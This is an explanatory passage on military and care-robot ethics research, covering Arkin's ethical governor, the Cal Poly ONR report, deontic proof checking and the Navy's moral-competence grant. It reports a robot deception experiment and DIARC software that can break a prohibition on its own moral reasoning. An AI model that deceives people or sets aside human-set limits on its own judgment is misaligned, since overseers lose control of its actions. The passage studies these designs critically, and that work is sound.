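The ethical adaptor changes the robot's conduct after something has gone wrong. According to the Moral Machines blog post *Guilty robots make it into NYT* (2009), Arkin considered remorse, compassion and shame but settled on guilt. Arkin's *Moral Emotions for Robots* explains that guilt follows from breaking a moral rule, especially where others suffer, and can lead to constructive change. The robot's "guilt" is a quantity, not a feeling, which the program computes from a mathematical model by two psychologists, Smits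 and De Boeck. Barker's *Robotic Guilt*, a summary of a *New York Times* report, says the program compares a weapon's expected destruction with the actual destruction. If the gap pushes guilt past a threshold, the robot stops using the weapon.

The adaptor could also change the rules themselves, but only between missions, and the operator had to be told of every change. It learned only from harm that had already happened, and it depended on an accurate count of that harm. If the robot mistook dead civilians for dead fighters, the adaptor would detect no unexpected harm and would not raise the robot's guilt level.

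Before a mission, the responsibility advisor requires the operator to confirm that he has had the right training, then to read every obligation that could lead the robot to kill and tick a box to accept each one. The advisor also shows how ethicists judged similar missions in the past. The robot can go only after a final authorization.

During the mission, people can stop the robot from attacking or order an attack it has refused. Arkin compared the override that stops an attack to a big red button. If the robot refuses to attack and the operator insists, the advisor explains the refusal and two people must sign before the robot will fire. Military lawyers then receive a message, which Arkin hoped would discourage illegal attacks. Arkin and colleagues argued that the robot must follow the laws of war whatever the consequences, and that only a human could set them aside, in the face of an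 imminent catastrophe.

This is hard to reconcile with their answer, "an unequivocal yes", to the question of whether a robot has a right to refuse an unethical order. If two people can overrule a robot's refusal, the robot has something weaker than a right to refuse. Its refusal can make a bad order slower to carry out, more public and easier to prosecute. That may be the most one would want from a machine, and it would have helped in some real cases, but it would not help if the whole command had decided to break the law.

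### A convoy, a hospital and a taxi

Arkin, Patrick Ulam and Brittany Duncan tested the governor on a simulated drone that patrolled a fixed route with four Hellfire missiles and two 500-pound bombs. In one scenario, the drone finds an enemy convoy inside a zone where it has permission to attack. There is a hospital close by to the west, a crowded apartment building to the north, and a parked taxi to the south.

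The control program proposes an attack, because the team had set it to attack any enemy it identified so that the governor would have something to check. The governor records the facts of the case as statements and compares them with its rules. No prohibition applies, since the convoy is inside the zone and is neither a hospital nor cultural property. The only obligation that applies is a rule that the robot must engage enemy convoys, so the governor permits the attack.

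The governor then checks proportionality. The team rated the importance of targets from 1 to 5 and set the worst civilian harm the governor would allow at each level: none at 1, low at 2, medium at 3 and 4, and high at 5. The convoy rated a 2. The governor starts with the most effective weapon, the bomb. By the team's invented figures, a bomb has a 90 percent chance of destroying a small convoy and a missile has a 20 percent chance. But the bomb can damage buildings within 500 feet and hurt civilians within 2,000 feet. The governor tests different release points, rejects any that would damage the hospital or the apartment building, and picks the one with the fewest expected deaths. The drone then bombs the convoy without damaging either building, but the people in the taxi may die.

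The governor worked as designed, but the taxi shows how much depends on an easily missed choice in the program. The governor searches for the release point that does the least harm, but it doesn't do the same for weapons. It stops at the first weapon whose toll falls within the limit. A missile could hurt civilians only within 20 feet, so it might have spared the taxi, but the governor never considered one. If the team had entered a rating of 1 instead of 2 for the convoy before the mission, the governor would have had to try the missile or hold fire. A commander might still prefer the bomb, given the missile's poor odds.

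In the other published scenario, the drone finds enemy soldiers at a funeral in a cemetery, and the governor blocks the attack because a cemetery counts as cultural property. Journalists and bloggers liked this example. In a 2014 talk, Arkin traced it to a 2006 news report that American military personnel, without a governor, had declined to bomb a group of Taliban at a funeral.

The team simulated all of this, including the guilt. They assumed that the robot could identify its targets accurately and measure how sure it was, which they called a major assumption. The drone therefore did not have to tell an enemy convoy from a line of farm trucks. Like the Andersons with MedEthEx, the team automated the step from facts to verdict and left others to supply the facts.

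### Could robots fight more ethically than soldiers?

Arkin's larger claim was that robots need only be better than people, not perfect. *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* gives his reasons. A robot does not have to protect itself, so it can hold fire when it is unsure who is in front of it. It can operate without anger or fear. It may one day have better sensors than human eyes and combine information faster than people do. It can avoid "scenario fulfillment", the habit of fitting new information to existing expectations, which probably contributed to the USS *Vincennes* shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. A robot working with soldiers could also report their crimes.

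For the human side of the comparison, Arkin relied on a 2006 study from the Army Surgeon General's office of soldiers and marines in Iraq. About 10 percent said they had mistreated noncombatants by hitting or kicking them or damaging property unnecessarily. Seventeen percent agreed that all noncombatants should be treated as insurgents. Only 47 percent of soldiers and 38 percent of marines agreed that noncombatants deserved dignity and respect. Fewer than half said they would report a comrade for unethical behavior.

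These figures, reported by the soldiers themselves, are bad, but nobody had comparable figures for robots. In 2014 Arkin still listed how to measure the ethical performance of machines as an open research question. By then he also wanted to restrict such robots to wars between states and to narrow tasks, such as clearing rooms, countering snipers or guarding a demilitarized zone. The misconduct that motivated the argument took place in Iraq, in a war against insurgents, for which he did not recommend the robots.

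The argument from self-preservation is probably the strongest because it requires no moral ability in the machine. But it supports robots in general more than autonomous ones, because a soldier who steers a robot from a distance can also wait safely. Arkin answered that distance brings other dangers. He cited documented abuses with remotely piloted drones and research on how easy it is to kill people one cannot see, and he argued that battle was becoming too fast for human judgment.

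Noel Sharkey, a roboticist at the University of Sheffield, became Arkin's best-known technical critic. He argued that no robot could reliably tell a civilian from a combatant or weigh civilian deaths against a military gain. In his view, better cameras would not be enough, because the laws of war define a civilian mostly as someone who is not a combatant, and applying that definition in a village requires understanding what people are doing and why.

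Arkin largely agreed about the present. In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, he described his results as "baby-steps" and expected success "not soon and not easily". He denied that there was any basic scientific barrier and compared the sceptics to people who might once have ruled out supersonic aircraft. He thought it wrong to forbid research that could save civilians. The two men disagreed mainly about the future, and about what to do while the question stays open. The 2009 project could not settle that question because it assumed the ability in dispute. One of the governor's rules, for example, is to treat an enemy who is wounded or surrenders as a noncombatant and call friendly forces to take him prisoner. Five years later, Arkin still listed recognizing such a person as an unsolved problem.

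The philosopher Robert Sparrow raised a different objection. He argued that a just war requires someone to be held responsible for war crimes, and that nobody can fairly be held responsible for those a fully autonomous weapon commits. In his view, the commander did not choose the act, so punishing him would be unjust to him and to the victims. Arkin and colleagues replied that armies already use weapons with some autonomy, such as cruise missiles and the Navy's Phalanx gun, and that few people consider them unethical for that reason. They also claimed that the responsibility advisor solves the problem by making each person's responsibility explicit in advance, though they admitted it would be naive to expect it to resolve every difficulty.

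The advisor does not fully answer Sparrow's objection. A commander who has ticked every box has accepted the blame, but he has no more control over what the robot does next, and blaming him was unfair because he lacked that control. Arkin's better answer was that his robot was not autonomous in the philosopher's sense. Once it had its mission, it could pick and attack a target without further human help, but it had no free will, and anyone could inspect its rules. On that view, a robot that commits a crime is a defective or misused weapon, and investigators can look for a negligent designer or reckless commander as usual.

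That answer works only as long as people can predict what the robot will do. Andreas Matthias, who introduced the phrase "responsibility gap", argued that they cannot predict what learning machines will do, because the operator no longer knows what rules the machine is following. Arkin and colleagues kept opaque forms of machine learning out of the ethical components to avoid this problem. The governor's rules are explicit statements, and a new one takes effect only between missions. But the restriction does not cover the perception system, which classifies a figure in a doorway as a fighter or a civilian. If engineers build that system with machine learning, as seems likely, the governor will apply transparent rules to classifications that nobody can inspect, and the responsibility gap will return.

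In January 2008, Schneier posted the design report's conclusion on his security blog under the title *Ethics of Autonomous Military Robots*. One commenter found the work interesting but suggested replacing "ethics" with "rules of engagement" throughout. The suggestion was reasonable, because the governor enforces law and orders and does not help where the law is silent or the rules of engagement are themselves too permissive. Arkin chose the laws of war because nations had already agreed on them, which let him avoid the kind of ethical dispute that had troubled the Andersons.

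Some objections do not depend on how well the robots behave. In the Army's survey, 69 percent of respondents thought robots would make wars easier to start. Even if robots killed fewer civilians in each war, more civilians could die overall if there were more wars. Arkin listed this worry along with others, such as the spread of the technology and attacks by hackers, and wrote that he had good answers elsewhere. Many people also feel that it is wrong in itself for a machine to kill a person. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins observed in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants* that critics have found it hard to say why it should matter morally whether a soldier is killed by a machine or by another soldier.

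### What the Army did with the result

As far as the public record shows, the Army has not adopted the governor. Arkin told Communications of the ACM that researchers hand in a project and "get little or no feedback". He did not know whether the Defense Department intended to use the design, but officials kept talking to him, which he took as a possible sign of interest.

Defense officials had heard about Arkin's research. He spoke at a workshop for the Office of the Secretary of Defense in 2007, and in April 2009 he presented the work to the Army Science Board, which advises the Army's leaders, for its study of armed ground robots. In November 2012 the Defense Department issued a directive that restricted autonomy in weapons. Arkin welcomed it as close to a moratorium, which he preferred to the outright ban that campaigners wanted, but nothing links the directive to his research. In 2014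 he told a defense audience that the military wanted robots so that it could use fewer soldiers, fight over larger areas, strike farther and lose fewer of its own people, and that reducing ethical violations "does not yet appear anywhere".

Arkin easily found further support. By 2014 he had Navy money for related work and an NSF grant for an ethical design in health care. Arkin and Ulam had already suggested in *An ethical adaptor* (2009) that simulated guilt might be useful in caring for the elderly. *Competing Ethical Frameworks Mediated by Moral Emotions in HRI* (Arkin, Borenstein and Wagner, 2019) described a three-year NSF project on robots that use moral emotions to reconcile conflicting ethical theories. Military writers also took up the argument that machines could behave better in combat than people. A 2020 article from NDU Press, the publishing arm of the National Defense University,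 cited Arkin's book for this view.

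## What did the Navy pay for before 2014?

While Arkin designed his robot for the Army, the Navy's research office, ONR, paid Lin, Bekey and Abney at California Polytechnic State University (Cal Poly) to study the risks and ethics of robots like it. In December 2008 they produced a long analysis, with no new software or experiments. ONR also supported Arkin, and other defense money funded work on checking a robot's actions against rules before the robot carries them out.

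### The Cal Poly study

Patrick Lin, who directed the university's Ethics + Emerging Sciences Group, wrote *Autonomous Military Robotics* (2008) with George Bekey, founder of the robotics laboratory at the University of Southern California, and Keith Abney, another of the group's researchers. The report credits two ONR awards, N00014-07-1-1152 and N00014-08-1-1209. Both were grants, from fiscal years 2007 and 2008, as their numbers show. An earlier version with the same cover date credits only the 2007 grant. Neither title page gives an amount.

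The preface describes the work as a preliminary investigation to inform policymakers, the military, scientists and the public, but it does not quote ONR's request. Lin and colleagues wrote that they wanted to help guide research on autonomous military robotics, not "encumber" it. They pointed to genetically modified food, where companies had ignored public worries until a backlash slowed the whole industry. They were surprised that the Defense Department's roadmap for unmanned systems up to 2032 did not contain the word "ethics".

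They also thought the matter was urgent. Congress had called for a third of deep-strike aircraft to be unmanned by 2010 and a third of ground combat vehicles by 2015. The United States had already sent more than 5,000 robots to Iraq and Afghanistan, largely to deal with roadside bombs. In October 2007 a partly autonomous cannon in South Africa had malfunctioned, killing nine soldiers and wounding 14.

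Ethics + Emerging Sciences Group's *Ethics Report on Autonomous Military Robots Released* (2009), a press release, lists three well-known scholars of machine ethics, Colin Allen, Peter Asaro and Wendell Wallach, as consultants "retained" for the project. The Moral Machines blog also described Allen and Wallach as consultants. None of the three is an author, but Lin and colleagues credited many of the discussions in the chapter on programming morality to Allen and Wallach's book. They also drew on Asaro for the law of responsibility and for an objection to robot war.

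The preface also thanks Arkin and two of his main critics, Noel Sharkey and Robert Sparrow, for helpful discussions. ONR was therefore paying for a study that covered the objections to armed robots, though the authors had decided at the outset that research should continue.

### Rules, learning, or both

Lin and colleagues accepted Arkin's standard, that a robot need only behave better than soldiers do, and asked how engineers might build ethics into one. If engineers can foresee every situation a robot will meet, they can program the right response to each, and the robot never has to make a moral judgment. Allen and Wallach call this operational morality. A robot that meets situations its designers did not foresee needs functional morality, which is some ability to assess and respond to what matters morally.

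One way to provide that ability is to program in an ethical theory from the top down. Lin and colleagues considered several theories and found problems with each. Under Kant's ethics, people must act only on principles that they could will everyone to follow, and must never treat a person merely as a means. A robot that followed such rules rigidly could do terrible things in a case the rules did not anticipate. Utilitarianism, the theory behind the Andersons' first program, requires the robot to forecast the consequences of every action, which it may not have time to do. The theory can also justify sacrificing one person for others, which is why the Andersons had dropped it.

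Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to harm a human being, fail in a different way. A robot that doesn't know that water is contaminated can serve it without breaking a law. A criminal can get around the laws by having one robot place the dynamite, another attach the cord and a third light it. A robot with no grasp of context might stop a surgeon from cutting into a wounded soldier. An armed robot's job would require it to break the first law.

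They also argued against rule-based ethics on the ground that a military robot would choose its means but not its goals, which would come from its commander. On a strict Kantian view, they argued, the only ethics left to discuss would be the commander's, and the consequences of using the robot would be ignored. They called this "apparently conclusive" against duty-based ethics for military robots. I don't think it is conclusive, because a rule against shooting prisoners can constrain how a robot carries out an order even if the robot didn't choose the goal.

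The alternative is to let the robot learn from the bottom up. Engineers might breed programs over many generations, keeping the ones that behave best, or train a robot by reward and correction, much as parents raise a child. Breeding requires someone to define "best" in terms a computer can measure, which the method was supposed to make unnecessary. Learning systems also work best with one clear goal, and a robot on a battlefield would have several at once and poor information. A trained neural network, a program that learns patterns from examples, does not provide the reasons for its choices, which investigators would want after a wrongful killing.

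Lin and colleagues therefore preferred a mixture of some fixed rules and a good deal of learning. They argued that people also combine inherited tendencies with upbringing and experience. The Andersons' MedEthEx had already combined fixed duties with a learned rule on a small scale, but Lin and colleagues had something much more ambitious in mind.

### A code for the role of soldier

They proposed to organize the mixture around virtue ethics, the tradition from Aristotle that judges an agent's character rather than single acts. Virtues come from practice, which suits a machine that learns, but people can also state them in advance and use them to evaluate the machine's actions.

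The military setting gave them a further reason to favor virtues. An army wants a robot that will kill some people, spare others, and tell them apart in situations nobody planned for. They considered programming robots to be generally kind and letting the robots learn how to act on that, but general kindness does not describe this job. Virtues can vary with the role, so good eyesight is a virtue in a rifleman because it helps him do his job, while an auditor has different virtues. On this view, a professional code lists the virtues of one role. For a fighting robot it would be a "warrior code of ethics", which commanders might find familiar, since they already try to develop such a character in their troops.

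Tying ethics to a role makes the problem smaller, but it raises the question of which roles are acceptable. Lin and colleagues recognized that a hitman may be better at his work without a conscience, so they added that a true virtue must also help human life as a whole to flourish. This requirement rules out the hitman, but it brings back the broad moral question that the narrow role was meant to avoid. A warrior code is not enough to decide whether a given war, or a given way of fighting it, contributes to human flourishing, so someone still has to make that judgment.

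Nobody could build a virtuous robot in 2008, so for the time being Lin and colleagues recommended programming robots to obey the laws of war and the rules of engagement, and sending them only into situations that their limited "character" could handle. This comes close to Arkin's design, and it is a list of rules of the kind they had just criticized. They defended it, much as Arkin did, as a substitute for morality that avoids arguments about ethical theory. They also didn't see cultural disagreement about ethics as a problem, since the American military would use its own code whatever other nations believed.

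They acknowledged the stand-in's weakness, which is that the rules require soldiers to limit harm to civilians but seldom say by how much. May a robot kill one senior enemy officer if five civilians will die too? What if the attack will also do $10 million of unnecessary damage? A program may need exact numbers where a commander can use judgment, and Arkin's team invented those numbers for their simulation.

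### The risks

Many of the risks on their list concern responsibility. If a robot kills someone unlawfully, the blame might fall on the designer, the manufacturer, the procurement officer, the operator or the commander. The military could declare the commander responsible, but that would be unfair if poor testing had let a fault through. They also imagined a commander who orders a robot to attack a house full of insurgents. The robot refuses because its sensors, which can see through the walls, detect many children inside. Arkin let two people overrule such a refusal. Lin and colleagues left the question open, and added that if an army lets robots refuse orders, its soldiers may claim more freedom to refuse too.

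They were less patient with the worry, raised by Asaro and others, that robots would make wars easier to start. If it is wrong to make war less harmful to one's own side, they replied, then it is also wrong to improve battlefield medicine or wear armor. The comparison is partly fair, but medicine and armor only reduce the number of soldiers who die, while an army of robots could bring it close to zero. Politicians may treat a war with almost no deaths on their own side differently from one with merely fewer. The reply shows that the objection needs a limit, but not that it is wrong.

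They mostly asked how good robots would have to be at telling fighters from civilians. In their example, a girl chases a ball toward a robot in a building known to harbor terrorists. The robot might shoot her, but so might a frightened soldier. They doubted that we should hold machines to a standard that people don't meet, though most respondents to Arkin's Army survey would have disagreed.

Their most original contribution is probably what they called the first-generation problem, which is that nobody will know what mistakes autonomous robots make until some robots have made them. They proposed long testing, first in artificial settings with no people present, then in harder and more realistic stages, with civilians involved only at the end. Under this proposal, an army could deploy the robots once testing showed that, on average, they made no more mistakes than a typical soldier.

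The testing would catch many faults, but the errors that matter most are errors about people, and a test without people can't measure them well. The average can also mislead, because soldiers make different mistakes from one another, while a thousand robots with the same software may all make the same mistake on the same day. An army might reasonably demand a better average from the robots for that reason alone.

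Lin and colleagues listed many smaller concerns:

- An enemy could capture or hack a robot and turn it on its owners.
- Soldiers may trust one another less if a robot in the squad records and reports what they do.
- Occupied populations may resent robots, and a weaker enemy may turn to more desperate tactics.
- Police and security firms may adopt military robots, which could lead to more surveillance of the public.
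- Robots may one day have a claim to rights.

They also discussed Sharkey's concern about work like theirs, that the military might point to its ethicists as a reason to proceed without fixing anything. They thought outsiders would notice if defense officials ignored expert advice, though perhaps too late for the victims. They suggested judging the military's commitment by how much it spends on robot ethics, but their own report omitted the amounts of the two awards, so its readers could not apply that test.

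### What they recommended

They mainly advised continuing to develop the robots, but testing them for a long time and introducing them gradually. They rejected a halt to research because they thought few of the dangers were close enough to justify one. They asked for clearer rules on legal responsibility, more openness about military plans, and a better account of what a warrior code would contain.

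Because machines could not yet reliably recognize a legitimate target, they also suggested ways to make mistakes less deadly. An army could use lethal robots only inside a "kill box", a defined area of attack. It could build robots that shoot only at other machines or at weapons, or give robots nonlethal weapons until the robots prove reliable. It could also build them without an instinct for self-defense, so that a robot under threat could wait before shooting. This advice has held up better than the proposal for a virtuous robot because it does not require a machine with moral judgment.

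Lin and colleagues closed by urging early attention to ethics, before accidents or "irrational public fears" could derail research and national security. Research administrators in the Navy would have found that reason persuasive. Nothing in the report shows that ONR changed a program because of it, but people did read it. The university repository, which lists ONR as the publisher, has recorded 24,336 downloads of the report. Lin, Bekey and Abney (2009) turned the material into a book chapter, *Robots in War*, under the same two awards. By then Lin also listed the US Naval Academy as an affiliation.

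### Deceptive robots and checked orders

ONR money also went to Arkin at Georgia Tech. He and Alan Wagner, one of the students on the Army project, studied when a robot should deceive an opponent. Their program checked whether the two sides' interests conflicted and whether the deceiver stood to gain. They tested it in a game of hide-and-seek between robots. The hiding robot knocked over colored markers on the way to one hiding place and then hid somewhere else. It fooled the seeker in 15 of 20 trials and failed when it did not knock over the markers it meant to.

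The seeker was easy to fool because it relied on the markers, so the experiment shows little about deceiving a person. Its link to machine ethics is also indirect, because the program could work out when a lie would be useful but could not judge whether it was right. Arkin raised that question and called for public discussion of it. Wagner's related work on trust dealt with the opposite case, in which one party accepts a risk and relies on another to reduce it.

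Don Brutzman and his colleagues at the Naval Postgraduate School, the Navy's graduate university in California, took a more modest approach. In 2013 they proposed ethical checks for unmanned vehicles, including underwater ones. The group included George Lucas, a military ethicist whom the Cal Poly team had thanked in 2008. Under their scheme, people write the mission as a series of precise tasks and attach limits, such as areas the vehicle may not enter or actions that need permission. The vehicle's software checks these limits before and during the mission, but the robot doesn't reason about ethics. Responsibility stays with the people who gave the order, which suits a navy whose submarines and underwater vehicles are often out of contact. The scheme helps only with dangers that the planners thought of in advance. Because the group worked at a naval school, the Navy was supporting the work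 through the school whether or not ONR gave it a grant.

### Proof before action

Selmer Bringsjord, at Rensselaer, wanted a stronger guarantee. In 2006 he, Konstantine Arkoudas and Paul Bello proposed that a robot should do only what it can prove is permitted by a code that people have chosen. It should also do what the code requires and be able to explain its proofs in ordinary English. They wrote the codes in deontic logic, a branch of formal logic with symbols for "ought" and "may".

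Suppose a hospital robot is about to give a patient a painkiller. Let *S* stand for "the patient is in severe pain", *D* for "the drug is safe for this patient" and *G* for "the robot gives the drug". O(*G*) means that the robot ought to give it, and P(*G*) that it may. The proof has five steps:

1. If *S* and *D*, then O(*G*). This is a rule in the hospital's code.
2. *S* and *D* are both true, according to the nurse and the patient's chart.
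3. Therefore O(*G*), from steps 1 and 2.
4. If O(*G*), then P(*G*). This is a general principle of the logic: whatever one ought to do, one may do.
5. Therefore P(*G*), from steps 3 and 4.

The robot gives the drug only after a separate program has checked every step of the proof. Finding a proof can take a long time, but checking one is quick, so the part of the system people have to trust can be small. If nobody has recorded whether the drug is safe, step 2 fails and the robot does nothing, because it can't prove that giving the drug is allowed, even though it hasn't proved that giving it is wrong. Erring toward inaction is usually right for an armed robot, but it may not be when a patient is in pain.

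The method guarantees that the robot follows its code, but not that the code is good. Bringsjord and his colleagues discussed two robots caring for two patients, one on life support and the other in need of a very expensive painkiller. Under a harsh enough code, a robot could correctly prove that it ought to disconnect the life support. Bringsjord and his colleagues left the choice of code to human overseers. The method also doesn't supply the facts in step 2, a problem that Arkin and the Andersons left unsolved too.

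### Paul Bello

The Air Force Research Laboratory in Rome, New York, supported this early work and employed Bello when he wrote with Bringsjord on ethical robots.

By 2013 Bello had moved to ONR as program officer for cognitive science. That year he and Bringsjord published a paper on how to build a moral machine, with a different emphasis from the 2006 proposal. They argued that philosophers disagree about free will, personhood and moral responsibility and are unlikely to agree soon, so builders of moral machines should take account of the evidence on how people make moral judgments. As a start, they used a computer model of how people understand other minds to explain some ordinary intuitions about the self and responsibility.

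Bello, the program officer, was now publishing in a field his own program could fund, a year before he oversaw the 2014 grant. Anyone hoping for Navy money could read what he thought machine ethics was missing.

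## What was the Navy's 2014 grant on moral competence, and what did it produce?

In 2012, the Office of Naval Research (ONR) invited universities to compete for funding to study moral cognition and put Paul Bello in charge of the topic. It then awarded $7.5 million over five years to a team led by Matthias Scheutz at Tufts University. The team described what a morally competent robot would need to do, ran experiments on how people blame robots, programmed robots to refuse commands, and used formal logic to handle dilemmas. These pieces came from different laboratories, and little published evidence suggests that the team ever combined them all in one robot.

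### How the MURI program works

The money came from the Multidisciplinary University Research Initiative (MURI), through which the research offices of the Army, Navy and Air Force fund basic research by university teams from several disciplines. The Andersons and Arkin had each brought their own idea to an agency, but in a MURI competition the agencies publish the questions and researchers compete to answer them.

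The Office of Naval Research's *Broad Agency Announcement (BAA)* for fiscal year 2013 lists 23 topics, most of them in physics, chemistry and materials. Each topic had one or more "topic chiefs", officials who estimated how much money was available and answered applicants' questions. The competition had four steps:

1. By 9 October 2012, a team could send a white paper of up to four pages. The topic chief read it, alone or with a panel of government experts, and about two weeks later encouraged or discouraged a full proposal. The chief could also suggest a different mix of people.
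2. By 10 December, the team submitted a full proposal of up to 25 pages. Teams could do this even if the chief had discouraged them.
3. The program officer and other government scientists evaluated the proposals. They could consult university scientists, but only government staff could choose the winners.
4. The winning team received a grant for three years, which the agency could extend by two.

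The agency gave equal weight to the work's scientific merit, its chance of advancing the subject, its potential interest to the Defense Department, and the team's qualifications. The research had to be basic and unclassified. In deciding whether to fund the last two years, the agency would also consider how the work might affect the military's research priorities and technology.

According to the Department of Defense (2013), the Army and Navy offices received 193 white papers and 43 full proposals in that year's competition and made 15 awards worth $105 million. About one full proposal in three succeeded, but more than three-quarters of the teams that sent a white paper seem not to have submitted a full proposal. The topic chief could be the only person who read a white paper.

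### The call

Topic 23 was titled "Computational Foundations of Moral Cognition", and Bello was its only chief. In the description, ONR noted that moral decisions can have serious consequences in medicine, politics, law "and especially warfare". It wanted researchers to extend cognitive architectures, which are computer models of how the mind represents and processes information, so that the models could make everyday moral judgments and explain them.

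ONR was most interested in cases where formal norms, such as the rules of warfare, do not single out one action. Arkin's ethical governor had not resolved such cases. Applicants had to promise a proof of concept. The suggested themes included robots that help with damage control aboard a ship or evacuate casualties from the front line, and none required a robot to shoot.

In the description, ONR also singled out a question of "intense interest", which was whether people would trust a machine more if it reproduced some of the variation in human moral judgment and explained itself in ordinary terms, or if it followed a strict utilitarian calculation or a strict list of permissions and prohibitions. The Andersons' first program, Jeremy, was a strict utilitarian calculator, and Arkin's governor worked from a strict list. ONR was asking for something that neither had tried, and the wording suggests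 that it expected people to trust the more human kind of machine more.

The Tufts award almost certainly answered this call, though no public document states this. Bello oversaw both. The call's ceiling of $1.5 million a year for five years comes to $7.5 million, exactly the amount of the award, and the project's website carries the label "muri13". The next year's call, *DoD: Multidisciplinary Research Program of the University Initiative*, listed 24 topics, none of them on morality.

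ONR had expected grants to begin in July 2013, but the Tufts grant's number, N00014-14-1-0144, indicates that it dates from fiscal year 2014, which began that October. The universities did not announce it until May 2014. The reason for the delay is not on record.

### The team and the Navy's reasons

In a 2014 Defense One article, *Now The Military Is Going To Build Robots That Have Morals*, Tucker reported that the money would go to researchers at five universities. Three of them did most of the work. Scheutz's laboratory at Tufts supplied the robots and their software. Bertram Malle's laboratory at Brown studied how people make moral judgments. At Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, Selmer Bringsjord, Naveen Govindarajulu and Mei Si worked on the logic. Rensselaer listed as consultants John Mikhail, a law professor at Georgetown, and Joshua Knobe, a philosopher at Yale who runs experiments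 on moral intuitions.

Bello told Tucker that self-driving cars were already legal in several states and that researchers were "playing catch-up" on the ethical and legal questions. He did not want the military to be similarly unprepared when lives were at stake. He said even an unarmed robot might have to make a moral decision, such as whom to evacuate first after a disaster. He expected most uses to be in rescue work and medicine, but added that "we can't take the idea of in-theater robots completely off the table".

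"In-theater" means in a combat zone. The term also covers a robot that carries stretchers there, so the remark was not a plan to arm robots. It does show that ONR had not limited the research to peaceful uses, and a program officer who had ruled out armed robots would probably have put it differently.

### The directive on autonomous weapons

Tucker also wrote, incorrectly, that the United States military "prohibits lethal fully autonomous robots". Such a ban would have kept anyone from using the Navy's research in a weapon that makes its own decisions.

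The policy was Defense Department Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, issued in November 2012. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by a human operator. Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but the department did not define "appropriate". Three kinds of weapon could go ahead under the ordinary rules:

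- semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that a person has selected;
- autonomous weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks while a person supervises, as long as they do not select people as targets;
- autonomous weapons that use nonlethal means, such as jamming, against equipment.

Anything else, including a robot that chooses which people to kill, needed approval from two under secretaries of defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, once before formal development and again before fielding. The deputy secretary of defense could waive the review in cases of urgent military need. The military had therefore made such weapons hard to approve but had not banned them.

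Tucker supported his claim with a sentence from the directive that covers only semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned vehicles and bars them from choosing new targets if they lose contact with their operators. The Defense Department revised the directive in January 2023. It kept the senior review, changed some of the officials who conduct it, set up a working group to support them, and added the department's ethical principles for artificial intelligence, but it did not add a ban either. The review starts at formal development, so it did not apply to basic research at Tufts.

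### The four parts of moral competence

The team had to define moral competence before they could build it into a robot. Malle and Scheutz (2014) divided it into four parts in *Moral Competence in Social Robots*. To illustrate each part, suppose a robot in a nursing home notices a visitor going through a sleeping resident's purse.

- **Norms, and the language to talk about them.** The robot must know that people may not take others' belongings, and it needs words such as "allowed", "steal" and "blame".
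- **Moral cognition and affect.** It must notice that a norm may have been broken and judge how badly. The visitor may be a daughter looking for house keys. Affect covers emotional responses, such as empathy for the resident.
- **Moral decision making and action.** It must choose what to do itself, such as asking the visitor, waking the resident or calling a nurse.
- **Moral communication.** It must be able to explain to the nurse why it called, and apologize to the daughter if it was wrong.

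Arkin's governor and the Andersons' programs had focused on moral decisions. Malle and Scheutz treated decision-making as one ability among several. This is probably the most useful part of their account, because much of ordinary moral life consists of noticing, blaming, excusing and explaining. In an interview with Brown University, Malle said it would be a grave mistake to hope to build a single "moral module" in a robot. He expected a network of processes instead.

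Scheutz described moral competence more simply, as the ability to learn, reason with, act on and talk about the laws and conventions on which people tend to agree. Psychologists can measure competence defined this way, and a laboratory can start work without settling which ethical theory is right. But people have agreed on terrible things, and under this definition a robot that had mastered the norms of an unjust community would be morally competent.

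### A robot with two duties

Scheutz and Malle's *Think and Do the Right Thing*, also from 2014, showed why a fixed set of rules can leave a robot stuck. In its example, a care robot looks after a man who can hardly move. It must keep his pain as low as possible and get permission from a remote supervisor before giving him medicine. One morning he is in terrible pain and asks for a painkiller. The robot knows the drug is harmless for him, but it cannot reach the supervisor because the connection is down.

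In the notation of Bringsjord's earlier work, O means "ought". Let *G* stand for "the robot gives the drug". The argument then runs as follows:

1. If the robot has no permission, then O(not *G*).
2. If the man is in pain, then O(*G*).
3. The robot has no permission.
4. The man is in pain.
5. Therefore O(not *G*), from steps 1 and 3.
6. Therefore O(*G*), from steps 2 and 4.
7. The robot cannot both give the drug and not give it.

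Bringsjord's 2006 scheme, which requires a robot to have a proof before it acts, does not help here because the robot can prove both that it ought to act and that it ought not to.

Scheutz and Malle suggested resolving the conflict with Kant's principle that we are obliged to do only what we can do. Since the robot cannot get permission, it has no duty to get it. They concluded that the robot could then also drop the rule against giving medicine without permission. That doesn't follow. A man who can't reach his neighbor to ask for her car has no duty to reach her, but he still may not take the car. The reasons to give the painkiller are that the patient is suffering and the drug is safe.

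The same faulty step could lead an armed robot to drop the requirement for authorization whenever its radio failed. The 2012 directive forbids a semi-autonomous weapon from picking new targets in that situation.

The paper also reports the first changes to DIARC, the control software that Scheutz's laboratory had been developing for years. DIARC's Action Manager carries out scripts, sequences of actions that lead to a goal. The new version takes a list of forbidden actions along with each script and checks every step against it. If a step is forbidden, it looks for a permitted alternative. If there is none, it uses a separate moral reasoning program, if one is present, to determine whether breaking the rule would be better than keeping it. If so, the robot performs the forbidden action. Otherwise the script fails. The program records each step so that people can later see why the robot did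 what it did.

Arkin had let only people set a prohibition aside, but in DIARC the software could do it. That would help the man in pain, but it makes the system depend much more on its moral reasoner, which the 2014 paper did not provide.

Scheutz and Malle also let people forbid outcomes instead of actions, because it is easier to forbid a patient's dehydration than to list every act that could lead to it. The robot then has to work out whether its goal implies a forbidden outcome. That search may never end, and they had no settled method for deciding when to stop it.

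### Whom people blame

In *Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?*, Malle, Scheutz and colleagues (2015) compared how people judge a robot and a human who do the same thing. Their two online experiments, with 316 participants in all, used a dilemma set in a mine. A train with no brakes is about to kill the four miners aboard. A repairman, or in another version a repair robot, can switch it onto a side track, where it will kill one miner instead.

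The participants expected the robot, more than the man, to sacrifice one miner to save four, and they blamed the robot more than the man for doing nothing. Most thought it permissible for the man to make the sacrifice, but they blamed him more for making it than for doing nothing. The paper, subtitled "People Apply Different Moral Norms to Human and Robot Agents," won a prize at its conference.

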